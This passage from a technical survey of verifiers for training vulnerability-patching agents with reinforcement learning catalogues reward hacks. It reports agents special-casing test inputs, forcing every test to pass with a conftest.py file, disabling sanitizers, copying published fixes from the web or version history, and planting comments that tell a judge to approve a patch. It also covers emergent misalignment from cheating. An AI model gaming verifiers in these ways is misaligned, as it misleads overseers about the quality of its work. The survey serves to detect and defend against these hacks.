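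The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adds that the task must either continue forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. A patching attempt ends, so the designer should set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise, the agent could keep the reward for reaching a promising state without finishing the repair.

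With no discounting, the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ add up to

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in general, shaping changes the total reward by the same amount for every attempt from the same starting state.

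This makes the method safe but useless for standard GRPO with one reward per rollout. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount, and the advantages don't change. A group in which every attempt fails still provides no signal. Shaping can speed up learning in methods that assign credit to individual steps, but that would require a different training setup. Shaping also doesn't change which policies are optimal, so if the verifier accepts guards at the crash site, a policy that writes them can remain optimal.

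## How verifier errors lead to reward hacking

Random errors in a verifier usually only slow training. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, as with LLM judges, because the model can learn the pattern. Many of the errors in patch verifiers are systematic in this way.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, whatever the attempt looks like. If a policy's attempts are correct with probability *p*, its expected reward is

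$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, a policy that is right 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.27, and one that is right 45% of the time earns about 0.52. When *a* + *b* is below 1, the more accurate policy earns more, just as it would with a perfect verifier. When *a* + *b* equals 1, all policies earn the same, and above 1 the less accurate policy earns more.

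GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *a*. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, this leaves the signal a perfect verifier would give, scaled by 1 − *a* − *b*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the share of wrong answers changes during training and finds the same boundary, at 1 − *a* − *b* = 0. Wrong answers take over when this value is negative and die out when it is positive, in which case the verifier's errors mainly affect how long that takes.

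Experiments with artificial noise mostly fit this theory. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites one in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) cites another in which training tolerated errors in 40% of verdicts.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, allow the two error rates to differ and correct the rewards for both, which improved training in their experiments. Egashira and colleagues say this type of correction effectively changes the learning rate. This may be because, if *a* and *b* in the formula are the same for every attempt, undoing them shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group equally, so it can't change which attempts rank highest.

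### Systematic errors in patch verification

Suppose a model has two ways to attempt a patch, and the verifier checks only the original PoC. The model can add a guard at the crash site, which passes 90% of the time but is correct only 10% of the time. Or it can look for the root cause, which is harder and passes only 45% of the time, but every patch that passes is correct. These figures are invented, but current agents often write guards at the crash site.

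| Strategy | Correct | Expected reward if errors were random | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at the crash site | 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Root-cause attempt | 45% | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If the model tries each strategy 100 times, 145 of the 200 attempts are wrong and the verifier accepts 80 of those. This gives a false-accept rate *a* of 0.55, and *b* is 0 because every correct patch passes. Since *a* + *b* is well below 1, the formula for random errors predicts that the root-cause strategy will earn more reward. But all 80 false accepts are guards, so the guard strategy earns twice as much.

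Suppose a GRPO group has four guards, which all pass, and four root-cause attempts, of which two pass. Each passing patch gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing patch gets −1.73. The root-cause attempts therefore average −0.58, even though the two that pass are correct and most of the guards are probably wrong.

If training continues until the model writes only guards, its pass rate rises from 67.5% to 90%, while its share of correct patches falls from 27.5% to 10%. Someone watching only the reward would think the model was improving.

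To prevent this, the verifier only has to reject more than 45 of the 80 wrong guards, so that guards pass less often than root-cause attempts. If PoC variants and output comparison caught 60 of them, guards would pass 30% of the time, and training would favour the root-cause strategy. Checks that catch only other kinds of wrong patch would lower the overall error rate without preventing this.

### Training with deliberately faulty verifiers

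Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always compare the model's reward with its true accuracy. With the perfect verifier, training raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They also trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, under several faulty verifiers.

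| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
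| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Systematic false rejects did less harm than false accepts because the models found ways around them. When the verifier rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. False rejects can still block learning if they cover a whole type of task.

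The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to solve the problem correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up its output. In one example, the made-up answer was −33.054 and the correct one was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues predict which faults cause a collapse by calculating the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing a trigger. When this average is negative, a collapse is likely if the trigger is common at the start of training, but if the trigger is rare, the behaviour tends to fade before it can spread. In the invented patching example, guards make up half of the attempts and are correct less often than average, so a collapse would be likely.

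The overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct answer on either side, while another accepted them on only one side. The second verifier therefore made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training with it led to worse results.

The researchers also tried switching to the perfect verifier for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough when the fault had only stopped improvement early, but they needed it every second step when the fault caused a collapse. This suggests that a designer who can't run a full set of patch checks on every step could still benefit from running them on some steps. In most of these runs, the model kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. A patching model might similarly add a needless guard to a correct fix.

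An arithmetic task with one trigger that works on every problem is much simpler than patching, but a patching model can also earn reward on many different bugs by repeatedly adding a guard at the crash site.

### Training on weak and strong test suites

Zhang studied errors that occur naturally in a test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ extends it with about 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the original tests and, in separate runs, on the extra tests alone. Both sets of runs used the same 250 exercises, 400 training steps and five random seeds.

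Zhang chose the main comparison in advance. On exercises held out from training, the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a harmless difference. Two other small models also stayed below the limit.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs, and the model's training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged about 48% to be wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage.

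Even so, the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the end of training as at the start. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones.

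The exercises where this would happen were also predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and marked the exercises where some passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the marked exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The small difference in final performance is weaker evidence than it looks, because training improved the models by only about two points on the held-out exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. An unplanned analysis also found a gap of 1.6 points on held-out exercises with weak tests, but that gap depended heavily on five exercises and didn't replicate cleanly in the other models.

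*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on tasks closer to patching, resolving issues in whole software repositories. In its controlled comparisons, strengthening the training tests improved performance on held-out tasks but lowered the apparent success rate on the training tasks. We would expect this pattern if the weaker tests had been accepting wrong patches.

The results are compatible. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned no more than a correct one, and no single mistake was rewarded across many exercises. In the arithmetic experiment, one easy behaviour earned a reward on every problem, and the models quickly adopted it. Patch training with only a PoC check is probably closer to the arithmetic experiment, but nobody seems to have published a comparison between a patching model trained on a PoC check and one trained on a full set of checks.

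### Kinds of reward hack

Reward hacks in patching can be divided into five kinds. Some produce wrong patches, while others produce correct patches that the model didn't work out from the code.

| Hack | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the symptom | Checking a value just before the crash | Incomplete patch |
| Special-casing test inputs | Returning the expected value for one test | Wrong patch |
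| Altering the tests or the grader | Ending the program before the tests run | Wrong patch |
| Retrieving the published fix | Copying it from a newer release | Correct patch |
| Recalling the fix from pretraining | Reproducing the maintainers' patch from memory | Correct patch |

Suppressing the symptom is the hardest kind of reward hacking to distinguish from an honest mistake. The agent that added an array check to mruby's virtual machine may have misdiagnosed the bug. If the verifier accepts the patch, training reinforces it whether or not the agent understood the bug.

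Special-casing is easier to recognise. In Rajan's audit, a language model asked to find exploits wrote a patch for the astronomy library Astropy that changes its behaviour only when it finds the names of two test functions on the call stack. Another exploit added a security option that was meant to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests.

Agents also write such patches without being asked to. Developers had fine-tuned a coding model on recorded attempts that passed their tests, and Rajan examined those attempts. One patch recognises the random seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a table. Other wrong patches are harmful without targeting the tests. One removes a login service's checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. The model learned from these patches by imitation, but an RL verifier using the same tests would have rewarded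 them too.

A model can make any patch pass by altering the grader. Zhang lists tricks that researchers have planted in test environments to see whether models will use them. A model can return an object that compares as equal to everything, so every comparison with an expected value succeeds. It can also make the program exit with a success code before the tests finish, or edit a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically.

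A patch verifier has similar weak points. If the agent can edit the build files, it could turn off the sanitizer, and the original PoC would then overflow the buffer without producing a report. The agent could also change how the fuzzing setup reads its input, so that the PoC no longer reaches the faulty code. The recorded fix for Skia had this effect. To prevent both, the verifier should use its own copies of the build scripts, fuzzing setup and tests, and accept only the agent's changes to the program's source.

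### Retrieving the published fix

Fixes for old vulnerabilities are usually public, so an agent with access to the internet or the project's later history may not need to write one. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five ways Xiaomi's models found existing fixes for general coding tasks.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Install a newer release | The model installed a later version of pytest and read its source code |
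| Download one file | It fetched the current version of an Astropy file from GitHub |
| Copy the whole project | It cloned the latest Matplotlib repository and read the relevant file |
| Look up the discussion | It read the change history of a Django bug report |
| Search for newer versions | It listed the available releases of Sphinx to find one with the fix |

Listing the available releases doesn't reveal the fix, but it is a step toward copying it.

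Le and colleagues found similar leaks when they used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch vulnerabilities. One involved a bug in xz, a compression package for Go, that let a function read unlimited input. The agent had web search on by default. After reading the bug description, it made four web requests, and the last one downloaded the commit with the official fix. Its patch passed both the PoC check and the developer's test.

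Another leak came from the version history of bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous HTML. The researchers had left the full history in place to see what would happen. The bug description mentioned an earlier issue, so the agent searched the history for that issue's number and found a commit that made the same change as the official fix. It then copied the commit almost line by line.

The third leak came from a mistake in file permissions, which the researchers had made in an early version of their system and later recreated. The agent ran with full administrator rights, and its instructions told it to look for build commands in a directory that also contained the official fix and the developer's test. The agent listed the directory, opened a configuration file and found the location of the fix. Its patch for PHP was identical to the official one.

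Stronger tests wouldn't catch this copying, because the copied patches are correct. The verifier would need to examine a record of the agent's actions, or the designer would need to remove the agent's access to the patches it copies. Blocking web tools isn't enough if the agent can still download files from the command line. Le and colleagues recommend running the agent without administrator rights and storing the evaluator's files where the agent can't read them.

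Some of this may not be cheating. A developer who learned that a bug had come back would also search the history for the previous fix, and Le and colleagues call the agent's search a perfectly reasonable strategy. But the model gets the same reward for finding a fix as for working one out. Searching is usually easier, so training favours it, and the model may learn little that would help with a new vulnerability that has no existing fix.

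Xiaomi's team also tried to change the model's behaviour directly. Before RL, they had the model identify the faulty reasoning in examples of its own hacks, correct that step and continue with the intended task. They then trained it on the corrected attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's behaviour but gives no measurements.

During the final RL runs, the grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and the share of attempts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2%. This share excludes any hacks the grader missed. In a training step of about 25,000 attempts, 2% would be about 500.

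### Recalling the fix from pretraining

A model can also reproduce a public fix that it saw during pretraining. Isolating the environment doesn't prevent this, and the agent's commands show no sign of it.

Shen and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of memorisation by measuring how closely patches for SEC-bench's 300 tasks resembled the maintainers' fixes. They adapted CodeBLEU into DiffBLEU, which compares the changed lines and the code that interacts with them. It treats added and removed lines separately and ignores comments and the wording of messages. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. Every patch above this threshold that they checked by hand looked memorised.

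Each model was tested first on its own, with only the vulnerable code, and then as an agent that had the whole repository and could run the program.

| Model | Model alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

In one example, Codex added the same length check in the same place as the maintainers of OpenEXR, an image library. Its patch differed in a comment, the wording of the error message and a small extra change to a loop. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents produce more patches like this because they read more of the surrounding code, which helps the model reproduce a fix it memorized.

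Another possible explanation is that correct patches for a small bug often look alike, and an agent that can run the program probably writes more of them. Many programmers would fix the record parser with nearly the same line as its maintainers. In Rajan's audit, a model was asked for wrong patches and wasn't shown the reference patch, but it still produced the reference patch in 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests. He notes that the shortest patch that passes is often the real fix, although memorisation could also explain some of these matches.

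The 25% figure is therefore better read as a warning about memorisation than as a measurement of it. A more direct test would compare the model's performance on similar bugs fixed before and after its training data was collected. PatchBench's method of moving and rewriting old bugs would also be useful for training tasks, because otherwise a model could earn reward by getting better at recalling old fixes.

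### Effects beyond the training task

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage code in separate tests.

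In another version of the experiment, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends partly on whether the model learns to treat cheating as going against what people want.

This matters for patching because many false accepts don't look like cheating. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment read as honest attempts, so they lack the feature that seems to cause the wider effects. The same may be true of a patch with an incomplete guard. A patch that recognises the test's random seeds or switches off the sanitizer is much closer to what the Anthropic researchers studied. They also made cheating more likely than usual by describing the methods in advance and choosing environments where those methods worked.

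A model that rarely cheats may still be able to. Zhang cites an experiment in which the rate of cheating fell to 3% in a model trained with a correct reward, but the model could still exploit the tests.

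## Testing a verifier by execution and by attack

A designer can find many of these weaknesses before training starts by running the verifier on patches whose correct verdict is known. A strong model can then look for more weaknesses by trying to earn the reward without doing the task.

### Patches with known verdicts

At minimum, a verifier must reject an empty patch, which leaves the bug in place, and accept the reference patch. For its general coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* requires the tests for the bug to fail before the reference patch and pass after it. The project's other tests must pass both times, and all these results must hold over eight reruns. For every vulnerability in their dataset, Le and colleagues ran the reference patch through the build, PoC, regression and developer's tests, and repaired or discarded the cases that failed.

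The empty patch shows whether the PoC still triggers the bug in this build. *TestJack* (2026), a tool for auditing coding benchmarks, uses the same control to find tests that pass without any fix. The reference patch shows whether the verifier rejects a correct fix. With its reference patch, the record parser rejects the 201-byte file, and the surrounding program might then exit with an error code. A verifier that treats every error code as a crash would wrongly fail this patch. Le and colleagues wrote their PoC scripts to report a failure only when the vulnerability itself causes a crash.

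Eight reruns catch very unstable tests but miss many slightly unstable ones. A test that wrongly fails one time in five has only a 17% chance of passing eight times in a row, but one that fails one time in twenty has a 66% chance. The slightly unstable test can still distort training. In a group of sixteen correct attempts, it fails at least one of them 56% of the time. If it fails exactly one, standard GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87, when all sixteen should have had an advantage of zero.

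Passing both controls is weak evidence that a verifier will judge other patches correctly. *Arctic-SWE* adds plausible but wrong patches that a competent programmer might write from the issue alone, such as a fix that covers the reported case but not the general one. It also adds correct patches that solve the issue differently from the reference. Of the test suites, 30.0% accepted a wrong patch and 17.6% rejected a correct one. The first figure is a lower bound, because the other suites may accept wrong patches that nobody tried.

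For the record parser, a set of controls could look like this:

| Patch | Correct verdict | Likely problem if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change | reject | The PoC doesn't trigger the bug in this build |
| Reference patch | accept | A test is faulty or unstable, or the reference is wrong |
| `return -1;` | reject | No test loads a valid record |
| Refuse only the exact PoC | reject | There are no PoC variants |
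| Reference without its second condition | reject | No test uses a truncated file |
| Reference rewritten with different variables and two `if` statements | accept | A check depends on the form of the fix |

The fifth patch is easy to produce automatically by deleting one condition from the reference. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a related method on Python tasks, generating wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then writing new tests to reject them. The new tests can be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, found 53 where a new test depended on a particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The final suites still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%, though some of those rejections may also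 be wrong.

### Removing the answer from the environment

Running the verifier on the empty and reference patches doesn't test whether the agent can find the fix in its environment. Preparing a task often involves building the project with the reference patch applied, which can leave the answer in compiled files, logs or caches. Xiaomi's team removes logs, caches, the verifier's old outputs, leftover patches, and any binaries or bytecode that the project generated. It keeps third-party libraries because the agent needs them to rebuild the project offline.

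Xiaomi's team keeps the version history up to the starting commit, while Le and colleagues delete the whole history and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. Deleting the history is safer for bugs that have come back, since an older commit may already contain the same fix. In the bluemonday case, the agent copied a commit that dealt with an earlier issue, so Xiaomi's rule would probably have left that commit in place. But deleting the history also deprives the agent of information a human engineer would have, such as why a check exists.

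Designers also have to cut off network access for the whole container, not only for the agent's web tools.

### Harness faults that fail correct patches

Faults in the harness, the software that runs the agent and then the verifier, can make a good patch look like a failure of the model. Le and colleagues noticed that some runs of Claude Code took tens of minutes longer than the builds and tests could explain. Before each shell command, Claude Code sent a request to a smaller model to check whether the command was safe. The researchers' proxy had no route to that model, so each command ran only after its request timed out, which took about 120 seconds. At that rate, thirty commands would add an hour to a run. The agent's log showed none of this, and the researchers found it only by reading the proxy's traffic.

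A fault like this does the most damage on large projects, where an agent runs more commands and is more likely to hit the time limit. In training, it would teach the model that attempts on such projects fail regardless of the patch.

Permissions can also be too tight. An agent that can't install a library the build needs may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Wrong permissions were the rarest of the faults and leaks that Le and colleagues describe, but they estimate that this problem still affected about 5% of cases in a full run. The most common problem was the clash between the agent's tests and the maintainers'.

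Missing build instructions have a similar effect. When Le and colleagues left them out of the task, the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the PoC fell from 92% (23 of 25 bugs) to 72% (18 of 25). The Go and Rust results changed much less, because those languages have standard build commands. A designer who wants to train patching rather than deciphering old build systems should include the instructions.

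Some faults raise no error. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A verifier with this fault could reject a correct patch after testing only part of it. The strict method could not apply any of his 25 passing attack patches in full, although SWE-bench's own harness accepted them with a more lenient tool. Running the reference patch through the same path as the model's patches would catch some of these silent faults. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) traced a failed control to the way its harness ran the check. After the repair, all five reference patches passed and all five empty ones failed.

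### Rajan's audit, step by step

Controls test the verifier on patches that a designer thought of, while an attacker looks for others. Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised twice since, covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan starts by giving an attacking language model the issue, the tests for the bug and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The model must write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

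The patches then go through SWE-bench's normal evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127, and 25 of them passed, on 14 tasks.

Next, Rajan checks whether each passing patch is wrong. He first removes copies of the reference patch with a text comparison that ignores spacing and comments. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing "exploit" was a copy of the reference. For the other 11, he compares each patch's behaviour with the reference's, using scripts like those in the section on judges and ignoring inputs on which the reference gives unstable results. All 11 tasks had at least one patch that behaved differently, so Rajan calls 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) hackable. Counting all 14 would have given a rate of 28.6%.

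He repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference patch and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

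The excerpt shows the attacker what to avoid. Without it, 31% of the passing patches (28 of 91) were the true fix, compared with 4% when the attacker had seen it. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would therefore overstate the number of exploits most when the attacker had not seen the excerpt.

The last column is the stricter measure. A patch that differs from the reference on an unusual input may be a valid alternative, but a difference on a case described in the issue is more likely to be a mistake.

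The audit's final step is to repair the tests by adding ones that pass on the reference patch and fail on the exploit. Suppose an attacker submits the parser patch that checks only for names over 32 bytes. A test with a truncated file would meet both conditions, because the reference patch rejects the file and the attacker's patch reads past the end of it. A test that expects an oversized name to be shortened to 32 bytes would fail on the reference patch, which rejects the name.

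Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed the first condition. Rajan examined six such tests and found ordinary errors, including a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed what the function's documentation said. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluated generated test suites on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and found that only 9.21% of the suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones.

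A new test has to be run to establish whether it works. Asking a judge isn't enough, since Rajan's judge was wrong in about half of the cases that execution could settle. But the repair itself can work when new tests are checked by running them. In the latest version of the audit, he confirmed exploits on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing, and he produced a verified test for all 23.

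### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan applied the same comparison to the 5,016 test-passing attempts from SWE-smith that developers had used to fine-tune the coding model from the previous section. He compared 873 patches that weren't identical to the reference, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as the order of results. In 15 cases, the patch used for training followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

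Two other training sets had lower rates. In R2E-Gym's data, 16.7% of patches differed on a stated case and 5.4% were judged wrong in the same kind of review. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% were wrong.

These results come from one author and cover ordinary Python bugs. The 49 benchmark tasks come from two projects, and the repair experiment had only eight hackable tasks. Models from a single family wrote the attacks, the tests and the reviews, and no person labelled the training patches. A vulnerability verifier that checks only the PoC would probably do worse, given how many patches in PatchBench stopped the PoC but failed the other checks. Nobody seems to have run this audit on security training data.

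### Xiaomi's auditor and hack agent

Rajan's attacker tries to produce wrong patches. Xiaomi also examines an ordinary coding agent, which makes four attempts at each general coding task. An auditing agent receives all four attempts with their patches, test results and full logs, along with the tests and the reference patch. It first writes down what a correct solution requires and whether the tests cover it, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. A passing attempt that the auditor considers wrong suggests a gap in the tests, and a failing one that it considers correct suggests that a test is too strict or that something went wrong during execution.

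The auditor is a language model and has the same weaknesses as a language model judge, but its verdict only sends a task for further review, so its mistakes don't enter the reward. Four attempts are too few to reliably catch a rare exploit, though. If an agent exploits a task in 5% of its attempts, there is an 81% chance that none of the four will contain the exploit.

Xiaomi therefore also uses a hack agent, which searches the prepared environments for leaks. It starts from known exploits, such as reading an installed copy of the target project, and looks for new ones. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent found many exploits the team had not seen in training. The team ran the agent again after each round of clean-up, often finding more, until it found none in any environment.

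During training, the team audits attempts offline, since the model may find hacks that the hack agent missed. The share of confirmed hacks mentioned earlier, under 2%, includes only detected hacks and probably covers only the general coding tasks, because Xiaomi doesn't use its grader on PoCs.

### Flaws that affect every task

When a weakness is in the shared evaluation software, one exploit can pass nearly every task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to search for such weaknesses. It first maps how a benchmark runs and where the evaluator handles data controlled by the agent being evaluated. It then scans for eight classes of flaw, builds an exploit, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point.

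BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. Its exploit for SWE-bench was a nine-line `conftest.py` file that changed every test result to a pass. The testing tool pytest loads files with that name automatically. SWE-bench restores the test files named in the maintainers' patch before it runs them, but it doesn't remove new files that the agent has added, so the exploit stayed in place.

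The eight classes apply to security verifiers too. The examples here are for PoC and patch tasks, and are not taken from BenchJack's audit.

| Class of flaw | Example in a security verifier |
|---|---|
| Agent and evaluator share an environment | The agent replaces the compiler that will build its patch |
| Answers within reach | The reference patch is in a directory the agent can read |
| Evaluator runs the agent's code | An exploit script runs inside the verifier's process |
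| Instructions aimed at a judge | A code comment tells the judge to approve the patch |
| Weak string matching | Any output containing "RecursionError" counts as a crash |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The verifier runs only the original PoC |
| Trust in output the agent can influence | The patched program prints a false test report |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access |

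Another coding agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack was run again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found ways around them on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent could still influence the environment in which the evaluator ran. In four benchmarks with better isolation, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10% within three rounds, and two of them reached zero. A designer should therefore separate the agent from the verifier before fixing individual exploits.

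### Attacker-fixer loops

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, repair verifiers one task at a time. They first asked three strong models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and found working exploits for 323. One task requires the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed it by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text, by installing empty packages with the right names, and by starting a fake process. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the others open.

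A language model can play all three roles in their loop. An attacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. A fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the change is undone. The loop ends when the attacker can't find another exploit or the budget runs out.

The solver matters because a fixer can block exploits by rejecting nearly every submission. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues saved compute by using the reference solution instead of a solver. The loop stopped every attack in their test set, but it also blocked a standard PyTorch function that most honest solutions use and the reference doesn't. As a result, the final verifier accepted none of the honest attempts. After the fixer relaxed two of its defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts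 passed and the attacks still failed.

Even with a solver, the loop made Terminal Bench too strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but its pass rate on honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer had added a test that rejected a legitimate change to a statistical model.

A newer version of the loop adds more protection for honest solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first move the verifier to its own sandbox and copy over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Each change to the verifier must then pass a review, and the changed verifier must accept a stored set of known good solutions and let a fresh solver succeed from the original instructions. A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked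 the resulting verifiers. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attack attempts that succeeded.

| Verifier | Attack, no hints | Attack with published exploits | Attack after reading the verifier | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation gave better protection than the loop against attackers who couldn't read the verifier, but almost none against one who could. The checks on each change also helped more honest attempts pass. When Zeng and colleagues collected a set of attacks and made a single repair without those checks, 83.0% of honest attempts passed, compared with 93.8% for a single repair with them.

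One of their tasks was to repair Astropy. The new sandbox initially received the whole project directory, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The loop narrowed the transfer to the one source file that needed changing.

A patch verifier for C programs could start with the same restriction, but an attacker could still exploit an attribute, supported by both Clang and GCC, that exempts a function from AddressSanitizer's checks. A patch that adds this attribute to the vulnerable function could hide some illegal accesses without fixing them. A fixer might then reject any patch that adds the attribute. Replaying known good patches would show whether the new rule is too broad, for example because it also rejects patches that only move existing code with the attribute.

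### Why a hackability rate needs an attacker's name

A rate like "22.4% hackable" depends on both the verifier and the attacker, including what the attacker could see and how many attempts it had. After the loop, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts without the verifier's source and 63.1% with it, against the same verifier. Rajan's rate for the same 49 tasks more than doubled when he changed the model. His three runs with Sonnet 5.5 each found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but together they found 35.

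The measured exploit rate also depends on the rule for confirming an exploit. On DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches (0.9%) as wrong. He counted a patch only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Rajan reports that *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using new tests that the reference patch passes. The two audits examined different models and attempts, so their rules don't explain the whole gap.

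Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Rajan's attacker had found exploits for 9 of DeepSWE's tasks, but the 12 wrong leaderboard patches came from eight other tasks, where ordinary models had passed with mistakes the attacker missed. He also changed the reference solution's output on 40 scientific tasks, for instance by scaling the numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result, though his one-shot attacks had broken none of them.

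In RL, the attacker that matters is the model in training, which normally can't read the verifier and is therefore weaker than the attackers in these loops. Zhong and colleagues give their attacker the source code to compensate for this kind of difference in ability. On one KernelBench task, an attacker with the source found that it could raise its score by slowing down the reference program it was timed against, and it reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the source found this trick.

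The model being trained makes far more attempts than an auditor does, and it is rewarded for the ones that work. If training samples a task ten times in groups of sixteen attempts, an exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts has an 80% chance of appearing at least once, and GRPO will then make it more common. An audit at the start of training also uses a weaker model than the one training will produce. Repeating the attack with recent checkpoints, and keeping every confirmed exploit as a permanent control, would keep the audit up to date as the model improves.

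## Expert review of verifiers over time

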